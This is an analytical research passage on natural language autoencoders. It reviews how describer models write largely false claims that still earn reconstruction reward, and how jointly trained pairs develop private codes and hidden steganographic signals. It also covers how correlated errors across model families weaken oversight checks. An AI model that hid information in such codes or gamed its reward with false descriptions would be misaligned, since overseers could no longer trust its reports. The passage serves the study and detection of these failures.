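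In the other run, Claude put a love of Carthage into the statements themselves, for example by comparing the items of a list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". That was harder to remove, but only 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 updates, and 0.6% after 200. At the end 2 in 1,000 did, and none showed affection for it (one was about Carthage College).

Training removes sentences that appear in every description, because they use up part of the 150-token limit without giving any information about which activation is being described. The describer gets more reward by using those tokens for something that varies with the activation. Zhang and Turner rightly count this as a degree of robustness, but false statements can also vary with the activation.

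In the main experiment, Claude was asked to identify the important features of each text and then write nonsense related to those features but "100% false". One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that participants had to bring silk, glue, scissors and plastic. But Claude didn't make everything false, and almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

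A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the descriptions of 1,000 texts that neither pair had trained on. It split each description into claims, scored each claim from 0 to 1, and skipped those it couldn't decide. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. They avoid "true" because nobody knows what the model being studied was computing.

| | Warm start on Claude's ordinary guesses | Warm start on false statements |
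|---|---|---|
| FVE when the generator reads Claude's text, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the trained pair | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false statements had a final reconstruction score 0.02 lower than the normal pair's, but made about a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction. The gap in plausible claims also narrowed, from about 21 percentage points to about 7, but almost entirely because the normal pair got worse. Denamganaï proved that two pairs can have the same score while their descriptions differ completely in what they tell a reader. These two pairs came close to that after ordinary training, without anyone rewriting their vocabulary.

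The other pair did worse, but more than nine in ten claims from the normal pair were also implausible. One test text described an exercise routine and broke off at "a manual exer". The normal pair described it as marketing for exercise rehabilitation, with elderly and disabled users. The other pair described it as a book on exercise for recovery programmes. Both correctly reported that the text ended in "exer".

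Qwen2.5-7B is also small and dated, and the Opus 4.6 describer is far more accurate, so we can't infer from this experiment how a Claude pair would turn out if it started with false descriptions. However, the Opus 4.6 pair was more truthful than the Qwen pair but had a lower FVE, at only 0.61.

### How false statements carry information

Zhang and Turner suggest two causes. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction accuracy, especially the final token, which even the deliberately false lists contained. *Some observations about NLA explanations* independently supports this. Descriptions from Anthropic's released pair for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, nearly always have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation with a comment, and the final token. Removing the first two did little harm to the reconstruction, but removing the third did a lot. Zhang and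 Turner then trained a pair on only the last paragraph of Claude's lists, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

*NLA explanations can be shortened* provides similar evidence. A small per-token penalty on the describer made its descriptions 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE. At the highest penalty, the descriptions shrank to a few words that repeated the end of the text. If the final token accounts for much of the score, the rest of a description can be wrong with little effect on it, and an overseer mostly learns the last word, which she already knew.

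The other suggested cause is that the false claims carry information about the text. They may share its theme, or vary with it in a less obvious pattern that the generator learns to use. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tested which words the generator relies on in a describer-generator pair for Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Replacing them with others of the same type, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and styles while leaving the specifics alone lowered it by only 0.072. The false names therefore carried information, as the swapped "cat" and "dog" did. However, some of the replaced quotations may have included the final words of the text, so the first cause could explain part of the drop. The two causes are compatible, and nobody has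 yet measured how much each contributes.

Descriptions can also carry this information without false names. The same post reports adding a second reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that occur in the original text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, and FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. So the describer could be much more accurate without reconstruction getting worse, but the ordinary reward did not favor accuracy. This was one run on one model, and the check only matches strings, so a description can use the right names and still say something false about them.

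A follow-up to Zhang and Turner's work used a warm start that trained the describer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. The describer quoted badly, and the pair's FVE before reinforcement learning was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal pair. Afterwards it was 0.67, level with the normal pair. Given a text about paleo diet recipes, the describer wrote a rambling imitation with invented contents and the correct last word. The experiment was quick, but it adds a third style of writing that gets about the same score.

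### When usefulness and false claims rise together

Are the useful descriptions and the false ones the same descriptions? Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated the two properties and tracked both during training. They reran Anthropic's method on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge the descriptions in three separate roles:

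- A judge of usefulness gets only the description and answers questions about the text or about what the target model did next.
- A judge of support gets the description and the text, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- A judge of writing gets only the description and counts defects such as contradictions, unfinished sentences and filler.

To test usefulness, they paired each text with a similar one that has a different answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book, so a description that only mentions lending and books doesn't help. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability the judge gives the right answer after reading the correct description than after reading the other text's description. This score roughly doubled in the first few hundred updates, from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4.

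Most of that increase came from the wrong description misleading the judge more, and a smaller part came from the right description helping more. With two possible answers and a judge who starts at chance, the right description can add at most 0.69 on this scale. It added 0.19 to 0.29 after the warm start and 0.31 to 0.49 later, so a reader could still learn clearly more from it.

Over the same period, the descriptions became less reliable. Lek and colleagues combine the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, $R$, with the number of writing defects per description, $D$ (here a count, not the describer), each relative to its value after the warm start:

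$$I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The correlation between this confabulation index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. In a typical Qwen example, the text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct about the subject, a stage name and the real name behind it, but contained the false names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

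These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that climb steadily during one training run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Half of the index also measures writing defects, which account for most of its rise. They increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per description and ended at around 1.5, so they must have roughly doubled, whereas the share of unsupported claims started high and rose by at most 11 percentage points. The absolute level of unsupported claims is more troubling than the correlations. In the four pairs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet the judge of usefulness could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

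### Information that squared error doesn't reward

Lek and colleagues also found a limit in the reward itself. Suppose that the generator is as good as it could possibly be. A description $z$ usually fits many activations, and the generator has to answer with a single one, $u$. Since all activations have length 1,

$$\lVert H - u\rVert^2 = \lVert H\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot H = 2 - 2\,u\cdot H$$

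Now average over all the activations $H$ that could lie behind $z$, and write $\mu(z)$ for their mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$$

The best $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which leaves an error of $2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$. The describer's best possible reward therefore depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description.

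Two true descriptions can carry the same amount of information, yet only one may reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose activations have just two numbers and four equally likely directions: right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. Without a description, the mean is $(0,0)$ and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which is one bit of information, but right and left cancel out, so the mean and the error don't change. The description "right or up" also carries one bit, but its mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a length of 0.71, and the error falls to 0.59.

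Under Barber and Agakov's inequality, squared error gives a loose lower bound on information because it treats the generator's guess as a single direction with some spread around it, which can't represent a guess of "left or right".

Lek and colleagues replaced the reward to fix this. In their version, Flow-NLA, the generator gets the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

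where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and it has to work out which part is noise. The describer's reward is the generator's accuracy across many noise levels. Say the true direction is right, and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. Without a description, the generator has to hedge between them. With "horizontal" it can discard up, and its error falls. Added up over the noise levels, the description now earns about one bit, which is what it is worth.

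The results for the best stage of each training run were:

| Target model | Reward | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
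| Apertus-v1.5-8B | squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Unsupported claims stayed close to their warm-start level or fell below it, and the descriptions remained about as useful for classification. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for two of the three models and better for Gemma.

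So descriptions can become more useful without containing more false claims. It is less clear why the new reward helps. The four directions show that squared error can ignore true information, but not that it encourages false information. Lek and colleagues also say that other differences between their runs limit what they can attribute to the reward. Flow-NLA still doesn't compare any claim with the text, and at least 60% of its claims remained unsupported. Lek and colleagues considered using the text in training, as the reward for matching names does, but worried that the describer would then drift from what it can extract from the activation alone.

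### Do false claims increase during training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner found that plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%, so implausible claims rose by about 13 percentage points. Lek and colleagues found a similar rise, of up to 11 points, in unsupported claims.

The measurements were made under very different conditions. The flat rate comes from Claude models with descriptions of up to about 500 tokens, and the rising rates come from much smaller open models with descriptions of up to 150 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start text for the Claude pairs, while Lek and colleagues used a Qwen model. Each team also used a different judge with different rules. Zhang and Turner's judge gave nonsensical claims a zero, so some of the decline they measured may be due to worsening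 prose, which both other teams found in their own pairs. Lek and colleagues count unsupported claims against the describer, even if the text doesn't contradict them, and leave out the many predictions in these descriptions about how the text continues.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Among the pairs that Anthropic released, those for the two largest models had the lowest share of unsupported claims, about 76%, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest. But these figures are from the end of training, and the dispute is about how the share changes during training. To settle it, someone would have to use the same judge to score both a Claude pair and a pair for a small open model at successive stages of training.

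Even a flat rate of false claims makes it hard to treat FVE as a sign of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected false claims to become rarer, because deleting them harms reconstruction less than deleting true ones. Instead, claims in the Claude descriptions became no more likely to be true as FVE rose from 0.3 or 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

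## Private codes between a jointly trained pair

Joint training rewards the describer for writing whatever its partner can use, and nothing requires the partner to take words in their ordinary sense. A *private code* is wording that a trained pair relies on even though its ordinary meaning is false or irrelevant. The example of swapping "cat" and "dog" showed that such codes are possible in principle. Jointly trained networks have also developed hidden codes in practice, including an early case involving images.

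### Black dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network drew a map from each photograph, and its partner turned the map back into a photograph. The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the color of the roofs and the position of the trees, so the partner should have had to guess these details. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as solid gray, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction.

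The area only looked solid. When the researchers boosted the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in it. To see whether the partner used this pattern, they added random noise $\eta$ to the map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(D(x) + \eta) - G(D(x)) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $D$ is the network that draws the map (the describer) and $G$ is its partner (the generator). Adding noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too faint to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction, while noise that varied gradually across the map did little harm. $G$ therefore got most of its information from the hidden pattern and little from the streets and buildings a person sees.

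Chu and colleagues could also take almost any map and add a faint pattern that made the partner produce a photograph of their choice. The longer the networks had trained, the fainter this pattern could be. Training adjusted the partner to decode whatever the other network encoded, which made it more sensitive to hidden signals.

### How a code could start in English

A describer can hide information in English through its choice of synonyms, the order of its points and the names it invents, even though English has no faint noise to hide it in. An accidental habit in these choices can become a code.

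Suppose that activations come in two equally common kinds, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that the difference between them has no obvious name in English. The describer always mentions a place. It initially writes "market" for 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and "forest" for the rest. For each word, the generator learns to output the average of the activations described with it, which is $(0.6, 0.4)$ for "market" and $(0.4, 0.6)$ for "forest". For an activation of $(1,0)$, writing "market" leaves a squared error of 0.32, and writing "forest" leaves 0.72. Training therefore makes "market" more common for this kind of activation, which moves the generator's average for "market" closer to $(1,0)$ and increases the word's advantage. In the end the word identifies the kind perfectly, whether or not the source text mentions a market.

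Denamganaï compares a jointly trained pair to the players in the philosopher David Lewis's signaling games, where a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on. In a natural language autoencoder, the warm start and the drift penalty discourage private codes, so whether one develops has to be tested experimentally.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes by changing a single claim in a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The audit puts reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

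$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \mathrm{floor}}{1 - \mathrm{floor}}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, and the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and activations that belong to other texts. Now take a description $z$ and replace one claim $c$ with a false alternative, leaving everything else as it was. The *grounding* of the claim is the resulting drop:

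$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05. The word is a little misleading, because it means only that the generator's output depends on the claim, which can still be false. The audit therefore also records whether each claim is true. A claim that is both grounded and false is a candidate for a private code.

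A false claim that helps the generator is only a candidate for a private code, because some false claims, such as the name of the wrong Korean king, would help any reader. To show that the code is private, you also have to show that the claim doesn't help a generator that didn't train with this describer.

On the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That share was 1.6% with a stricter threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% with a looser one of 0.02. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text as well as the intended claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The editor used for the reported figures changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

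The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by reconstruction. The topic that the activation was known to encode ranked first only 28% of the time. A description may also indicate its subject in several places, which would let the generator compensate for one flipped claim. This may be one reason *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found a large effect when it replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description together, though it used a different Qwen model.

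Changing the whole description gave a clearer result. A paraphrase kept 89% of the score, but masking all the content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that this pair passes the reconstruction test by *gist*, meaning that reconstruction depends on roughly what the text is about and on few of the individual details. Linear probes on the same activations were about a third as accurate for specific facts as for the general subject, so the describer may have had few specifics to report. Using a judge to pick the most truthful of five descriptions only reduced the share of false claims from 75% to 69%.

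Dingeto also tried to train the describer to be more grounded. The reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The describer had only merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### Mia at the market

Private codes appeared when Dingeto built a setting in which every fact was known. Small language models learned to predict simple stories that filled five slots in a fixed template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded an activation after the name, place and object had appeared in the text but before the activity or ending had, so the activation couldn't contain either of the last two. A describer and a generator then trained on these activations in the usual way, with a warm start on descriptions of the full story.

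In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The table shows what the describer wrote and how much the score fell when Dingeto flipped each word. The last two columns come from an experiment, described below, in which the target model had more training.

| Slot | Truth | Standard description | Drop | Description after training the target model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
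| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity (not yet in the text) | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending (not yet in the text) | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

The standard description scored 0.94, although its only true statement was the name, which the generator barely used. The score depended on three false statements. "Paint" is the strangest, because the activation held no information about the activity. The describer had to name some activity, so the pair could use that word to send information about something else.

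All five standard runs developed codes of this kind, three with stories and two with a second template about a marketplace. Dingeto then replaced the generator with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. If the new generator were simply worse, the grounding of true claims should have fallen too, but it survived. Another outside generator, trained on differently phrased descriptions that shared only the slot words, gave nearly the same result. This is good evidence that the wording worked only within the pair.

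The setting made codes unusually likely, though. The describer had only 6 to 20 words available for each slot, and the warm start had trained it to fill every slot, even when it couldn't determine the right value. It had few ways to convey anything else without giving words private meanings, whereas a describer that writes 150 tokens of free text has many more.

An intermediate experiment used real text and Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The describer named words that supposedly occurred in the last 64 tokens. Only 6% of them did, but 48% were grounded at the loosest threshold. This resembles the result of the story experiment, but Dingeto measured grounding only with the jointly trained generator, so some of the false words might also have helped an outside generator.

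### Training the target model instead

The method that worked in Dingeto's experiments changed the target model, the one being described, and left the describer's training as it was. While the target model was learning to predict text, small linear predictors were trained with it to read chosen facts, such as the place and the object, from its activations. This pushed the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. Afterwards, new describers reported them correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. The target model became only very slightly worse at predicting text.

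The effect was weaker in Pythia-160M, where the share of true words rose from 6% to 44%. The method also covers only facts chosen in advance, and it requires control over the target model's training. When Dingeto continued training without the extra predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Dingeto expected the codes to move to the slots that the predictors didn't cover, but training on even one slot prevented them everywhere, and the paper doesn't identify a mechanism.

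### Rewording, reordering and translating

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encoding in the Claude pairs with a different test. If a describer hides information in its choice of words or the order of its points, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should destroy that information, much as JPEG compression destroyed the pattern in the maps. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. They report "little evidence of steganography", the practice of hiding one message inside another.

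Denamganaï repeated the test on the released Qwen pair, having registered the opposite prediction beforehand. A model from outside the pair reworded the descriptions of 60 conversations. Denamganaï then measured how far the rebuilt activation moved, as a fraction of its distance from the one rebuilt from another conversation's description. The median was only 0.021, but about 5% of the rewrites moved the activation by more than 0.25, although a judge had confirmed that they kept the meaning.

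Denamganaï also compared the outside model's paraphrases with edits that used the describer's own next-best words. For the same amount of changed wording, the outside model's words caused a larger drop, by 0.073 ($p$ = 0.041). So the generator works slightly better with its partner's vocabulary. Shuffling all the words in a description caused a drop of 0.152, which Denamganaï attributes to a convention about word order. But a shuffled description is also harder for anyone else to understand, so a private convention isn't needed to explain this result.

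These findings are compatible with Dingeto's, because a careful paraphrase preserves false statements along with true ones. "Mia is at the market with a mirror" could become "The story has Mia, mirror in hand, at a market", which keeps the code words, so the generator can still use them. Translation is a somewhat harder test, since "market" becomes "marché", but a code survives if the generator has attached it to the idea of a market rather than to the English word. The rewriting tests are therefore good evidence against a code in style, synonyms or layout, but much weaker evidence against a code made of false claims.

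Two of the rewrites did lower FVE substantially in the Claude pairs: one condensed each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both remove information, so some loss is expected. That is a fair reply for the condensed descriptions. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the coherence rewrite must have removed some false claims. If those claims contributed to the reconstruction, they may have been close enough to the truth for any reader to use, or they may have been part of a private code. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the descriptions with a generator from outside the pair.

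### True accounts among close rivals

Denamganaï used lineups to test whether the descriptions help a reader tell a true account from a close rival. The test used 96 conversations between users and chatbots for the Qwen pair and 93 for the Gemma pair.

For each conversation, a model with the transcript wrote short accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight altered versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. In one account, for example, it changed the "reality-shifting adventure" the user was creating to a "time-traveling adventure". A filter removed any altered version whose new words occurred in the conversation. A reader then tried to pick out the true account using the description. The score is the share of altered versions ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

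Some rivals look wrong even to a reader who knows nothing about the conversation, perhaps because the edited phrase is slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore ran every lineup again with the description of a different conversation. This gives a floor, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

$$\mathrm{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}{1 - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

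In a separate identification test, the false options were true accounts of other conversations. The results for Qwen were:

| Reader | Evidence | Identification: score (floor) | Gain | Close rivals: score (floor) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | transcript | 0.970 (0.441) | 94.7% | 0.999 (0.603) | 99.7% |
| Judge | description | 0.857 (0.465) | 73.3% | 0.615 (0.563) | 12.0% |
| Qwen's own generator | description | 0.786 (0.486) | 58.4% | 0.526 (0.424) | 17.8% |
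| Gemma's generator | description | 0.806 (0.468) | 63.6% | 0.445 (0.323) | 18.1% |

The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained only 12% against close rivals with the Qwen pair's descriptions and about 26% with the Gemma pair's. To check that the judge was using the descriptions, Denamganaï added an invented word to the true account and stated in the description that this word was central. The judge then scored 0.976, so its poor results are due to the descriptions.

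Each of the two generators instead turned the description and the candidate accounts into activations, and ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the description's. The generators seem to do better than the judge on close rivals, but when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, their gains fell to 2.0% and 7.3%, neither distinguishable from zero. They had responded to the accounts' wording more than their claims. The judge's gain stayed at 12.5%, although with 96 conversations the difference between the judge and the generators is not significant.

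On the reworded accounts, Gemma's generator scored 0.721, the best result of any reader without the transcript. Its floor, the score with descriptions of the wrong conversations, was 0.699, so nearly all of its score came from the lineup itself. Correcting for this floor is imperfect, as Denamganaï acknowledges, because the description of another conversation may actively mislead a reader rather than leave it uninformed. The gain would then overstate how much the right description helps.

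### Exchanging the partners

The descriptions might contain the missing details in a private code that the judge can't read. The table includes two generators to test this. If Qwen's describer and generator shared such a code, Qwen's generator should gain more from the descriptions than Gemma's. Instead, its gain on close rivals was 0.3 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −7.4 to 6.8.

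With Gemma's descriptions, Denamganaï found that Gemma's own generator did gain more than Qwen's, by 12.2 points (interval 4.5 to 19.9). Denamganaï takes this as a sign that the Gemma pair shares conventions an outsider misses. But on reworded accounts, Gemma's generator gained 18 points less than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

The evidence for a code in the Gemma pair is therefore weak. Part of the 12.2 points may come from Gemma's generator being better at reading accounts in general. Averaging the two exchanges cancels any constant difference in skill and leaves the partner with an advantage of about 6 points on the original wording, but a disadvantage of about 12 points on reworded accounts.

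This exchange would also miss some codes. Suppose a generator has learned to read "dog" as cat, and the describer writes "dog" for a text about a cat. The generator decodes the description correctly, but it reads the candidate accounts the same way, so it picks the false account, "the text is about a dog". An outside generator reads "dog" literally and picks the same account, so the exchange shows no difference. It can detect only codes that a generator can read in addition to ordinary English. Dingeto's exchange avoids the problem because it measures reconstruction from the describer's words and has no separate accounts to interpret.

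Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's generator worked from another model's descriptions. The descriptions remained usable, but performance fell by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. So a good part of what these pairs gain in training may be specific to the pair. The pair may have developed a code, or the generator may just have adapted to its partner's style.

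### Encoded or left out

When a judge can't find a fact in a description, the describer may have left it out or expressed it in a form the judge can't read. A classifier trained on many labeled descriptions can help tell these cases apart, because it learns whatever word patterns go with the fact, including patterns that mean nothing in English.

Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (2026) used such a classifier on released pairs for a Qwen and a Gemma model. Each target model answered a question twice, once plainly and once under some influence, such as a user who says which answer they prefer. Sood then tried to recover three facts from the description of the second run. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results on a set of survey questions were:

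- at least 0.98 for the answer the model gave
- 0.81 to 0.92 for the direction of the influence, where it could be measured
- 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the influence had changed the answer

An overseer would care most about the last of these, but the descriptions contained hardly any trace of it, either in plain English or in any pattern of words and word pairs. The activations did contain some. In one comparison, a linear probe on the activations reached 0.765, while the classifier on the descriptions reached 0.577. The classifier scored much higher on another dataset, 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped.

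To find out why the describers left this out, Sood added a sentence to each description saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. The generator rebuilt the activation no better with the true sentence than with the false one, so reporting the fact would not have increased the describer's reward.

Sood also planted a word in every description of a run where the influence had worked, and in no others. To a reader, a private code would look much like this word, which reliably accompanies a fact without expressing it. The language model acting as judge did not detect the pattern, but a classifier with labeled examples could learn it easily.

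A pair that communicates in code can have the same round-trip score as a pair that communicates only the gist, but they fail different tests. A code puts the details in the text in a form only the partner can use, so changing the reader exposes it. When the text contains only the gist, every reader does equally badly, and exchanging generators shows nothing wrong, as happened with Qwen's pair. A lineup of close rivals shows that a reader lacks the details, but on its own it can't show whether the text omits or encodes them. Training a describer with several unrelated generators should discourage codes, because a false word that only one generator understands would earn less reward. It wouldn't discourage vagueness, since all the generators can use "a story about a girl on an outing".

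## When both sides come from the same model family

Training a describer and a generator together is one way to give them the same false reading of a description, but two models can also start out with one. Suppose another function in the hospital's software converts a dose into whole tablets with Python's built-in `round`. When a number lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, `round` picks the even one, so 2.5 tablets become 2. A describer that has wrongly learned that `round` always rounds halves up writes:

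> This function rounds the dose to the nearest whole tablet. It rounds halves up.

A generator that makes the same mistake about `round` turns these sentences back into a call to `round`. The new function is identical to the old one and passes every test, although the description is false. A generator that handles `round` correctly would have written code that turns 2.5 into 3, and it would have scored lower because a test with half a tablet would have caught the error.

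Models are especially likely to share misconceptions if they belong to the same *model family*, meaning they share a base model, a developer's training data or a line of distillation (training one model on another's output). Using models from the same family can distort a round-trip check in three ways. The models may make the same mistakes, as with `round`. A judge may give higher marks to text that resembles its own. Text may also carry hidden signals that affect a related model more than an unrelated one.

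### More agreement, less accuracy

Suppose that 80% of a describer's descriptions are right, and that a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 descriptions, it passes 760 right ones and 20 wrong ones. A description that passes is therefore right 97.4% of the time.

Suppose the checker shares the describer's misconception in 60% of the wrong cases, and always passes those. Of the 200 wrong descriptions, it passes these 120 plus 10% of the other 80, which makes 128. In total 888 descriptions pass, and 85.6% of them are right. Agreement has risen from 78% to 88.8%, so anyone who saw only the two pass rates would probably choose this checker, even though the share of wrong descriptions among those that pass has risen from one in 39 to one in seven.

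In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske distinguished *reliability*, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from *validity*, which is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. Two questionnaires with the same leading question will agree whatever the respondents are really like. Round-trip agreement between two copies of one model is likewise mostly evidence of reliability.

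Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having separate teams write the same program. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate work isn't enough. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input $x$. Two teams that never communicate both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over the inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x))$$

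If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, if programs fail half the time on the hardest fifth of inputs and never on the rest, each program fails on 10% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs, but they do so on 5%. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption experimentally in 1986. Programs written separately from the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

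If the two programs come from different kinds of teams, the covariance of the two difficulty functions replaces the variance. So a checker from another model family helps to the extent that different cases are hard for it.

### Is another developer's model enough?

Models from different developers have trouble with many of the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, on questions with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

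Sharing a developer or architecture explained only part of this agreement. In the larger set, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. In the smaller set, a shared developer added only 2. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture.

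Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because unrelated models will choose the same wrong answer when it is plausible, just as programmers who have never met will fail on the same hard input. Whatever the cause, shared errors limit what a majority vote can correct. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

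The trend may also be in the wrong direction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the probability that both give the same answer, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is what that probability would be for two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models by capability and compared each with models of similar capability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

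The most direct test of whether a different family helps is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false statements, either by answering yes or no or through a linear probe on their activations. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false statement with probability

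$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors. They call this probability the rate of false agreement. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement actually rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

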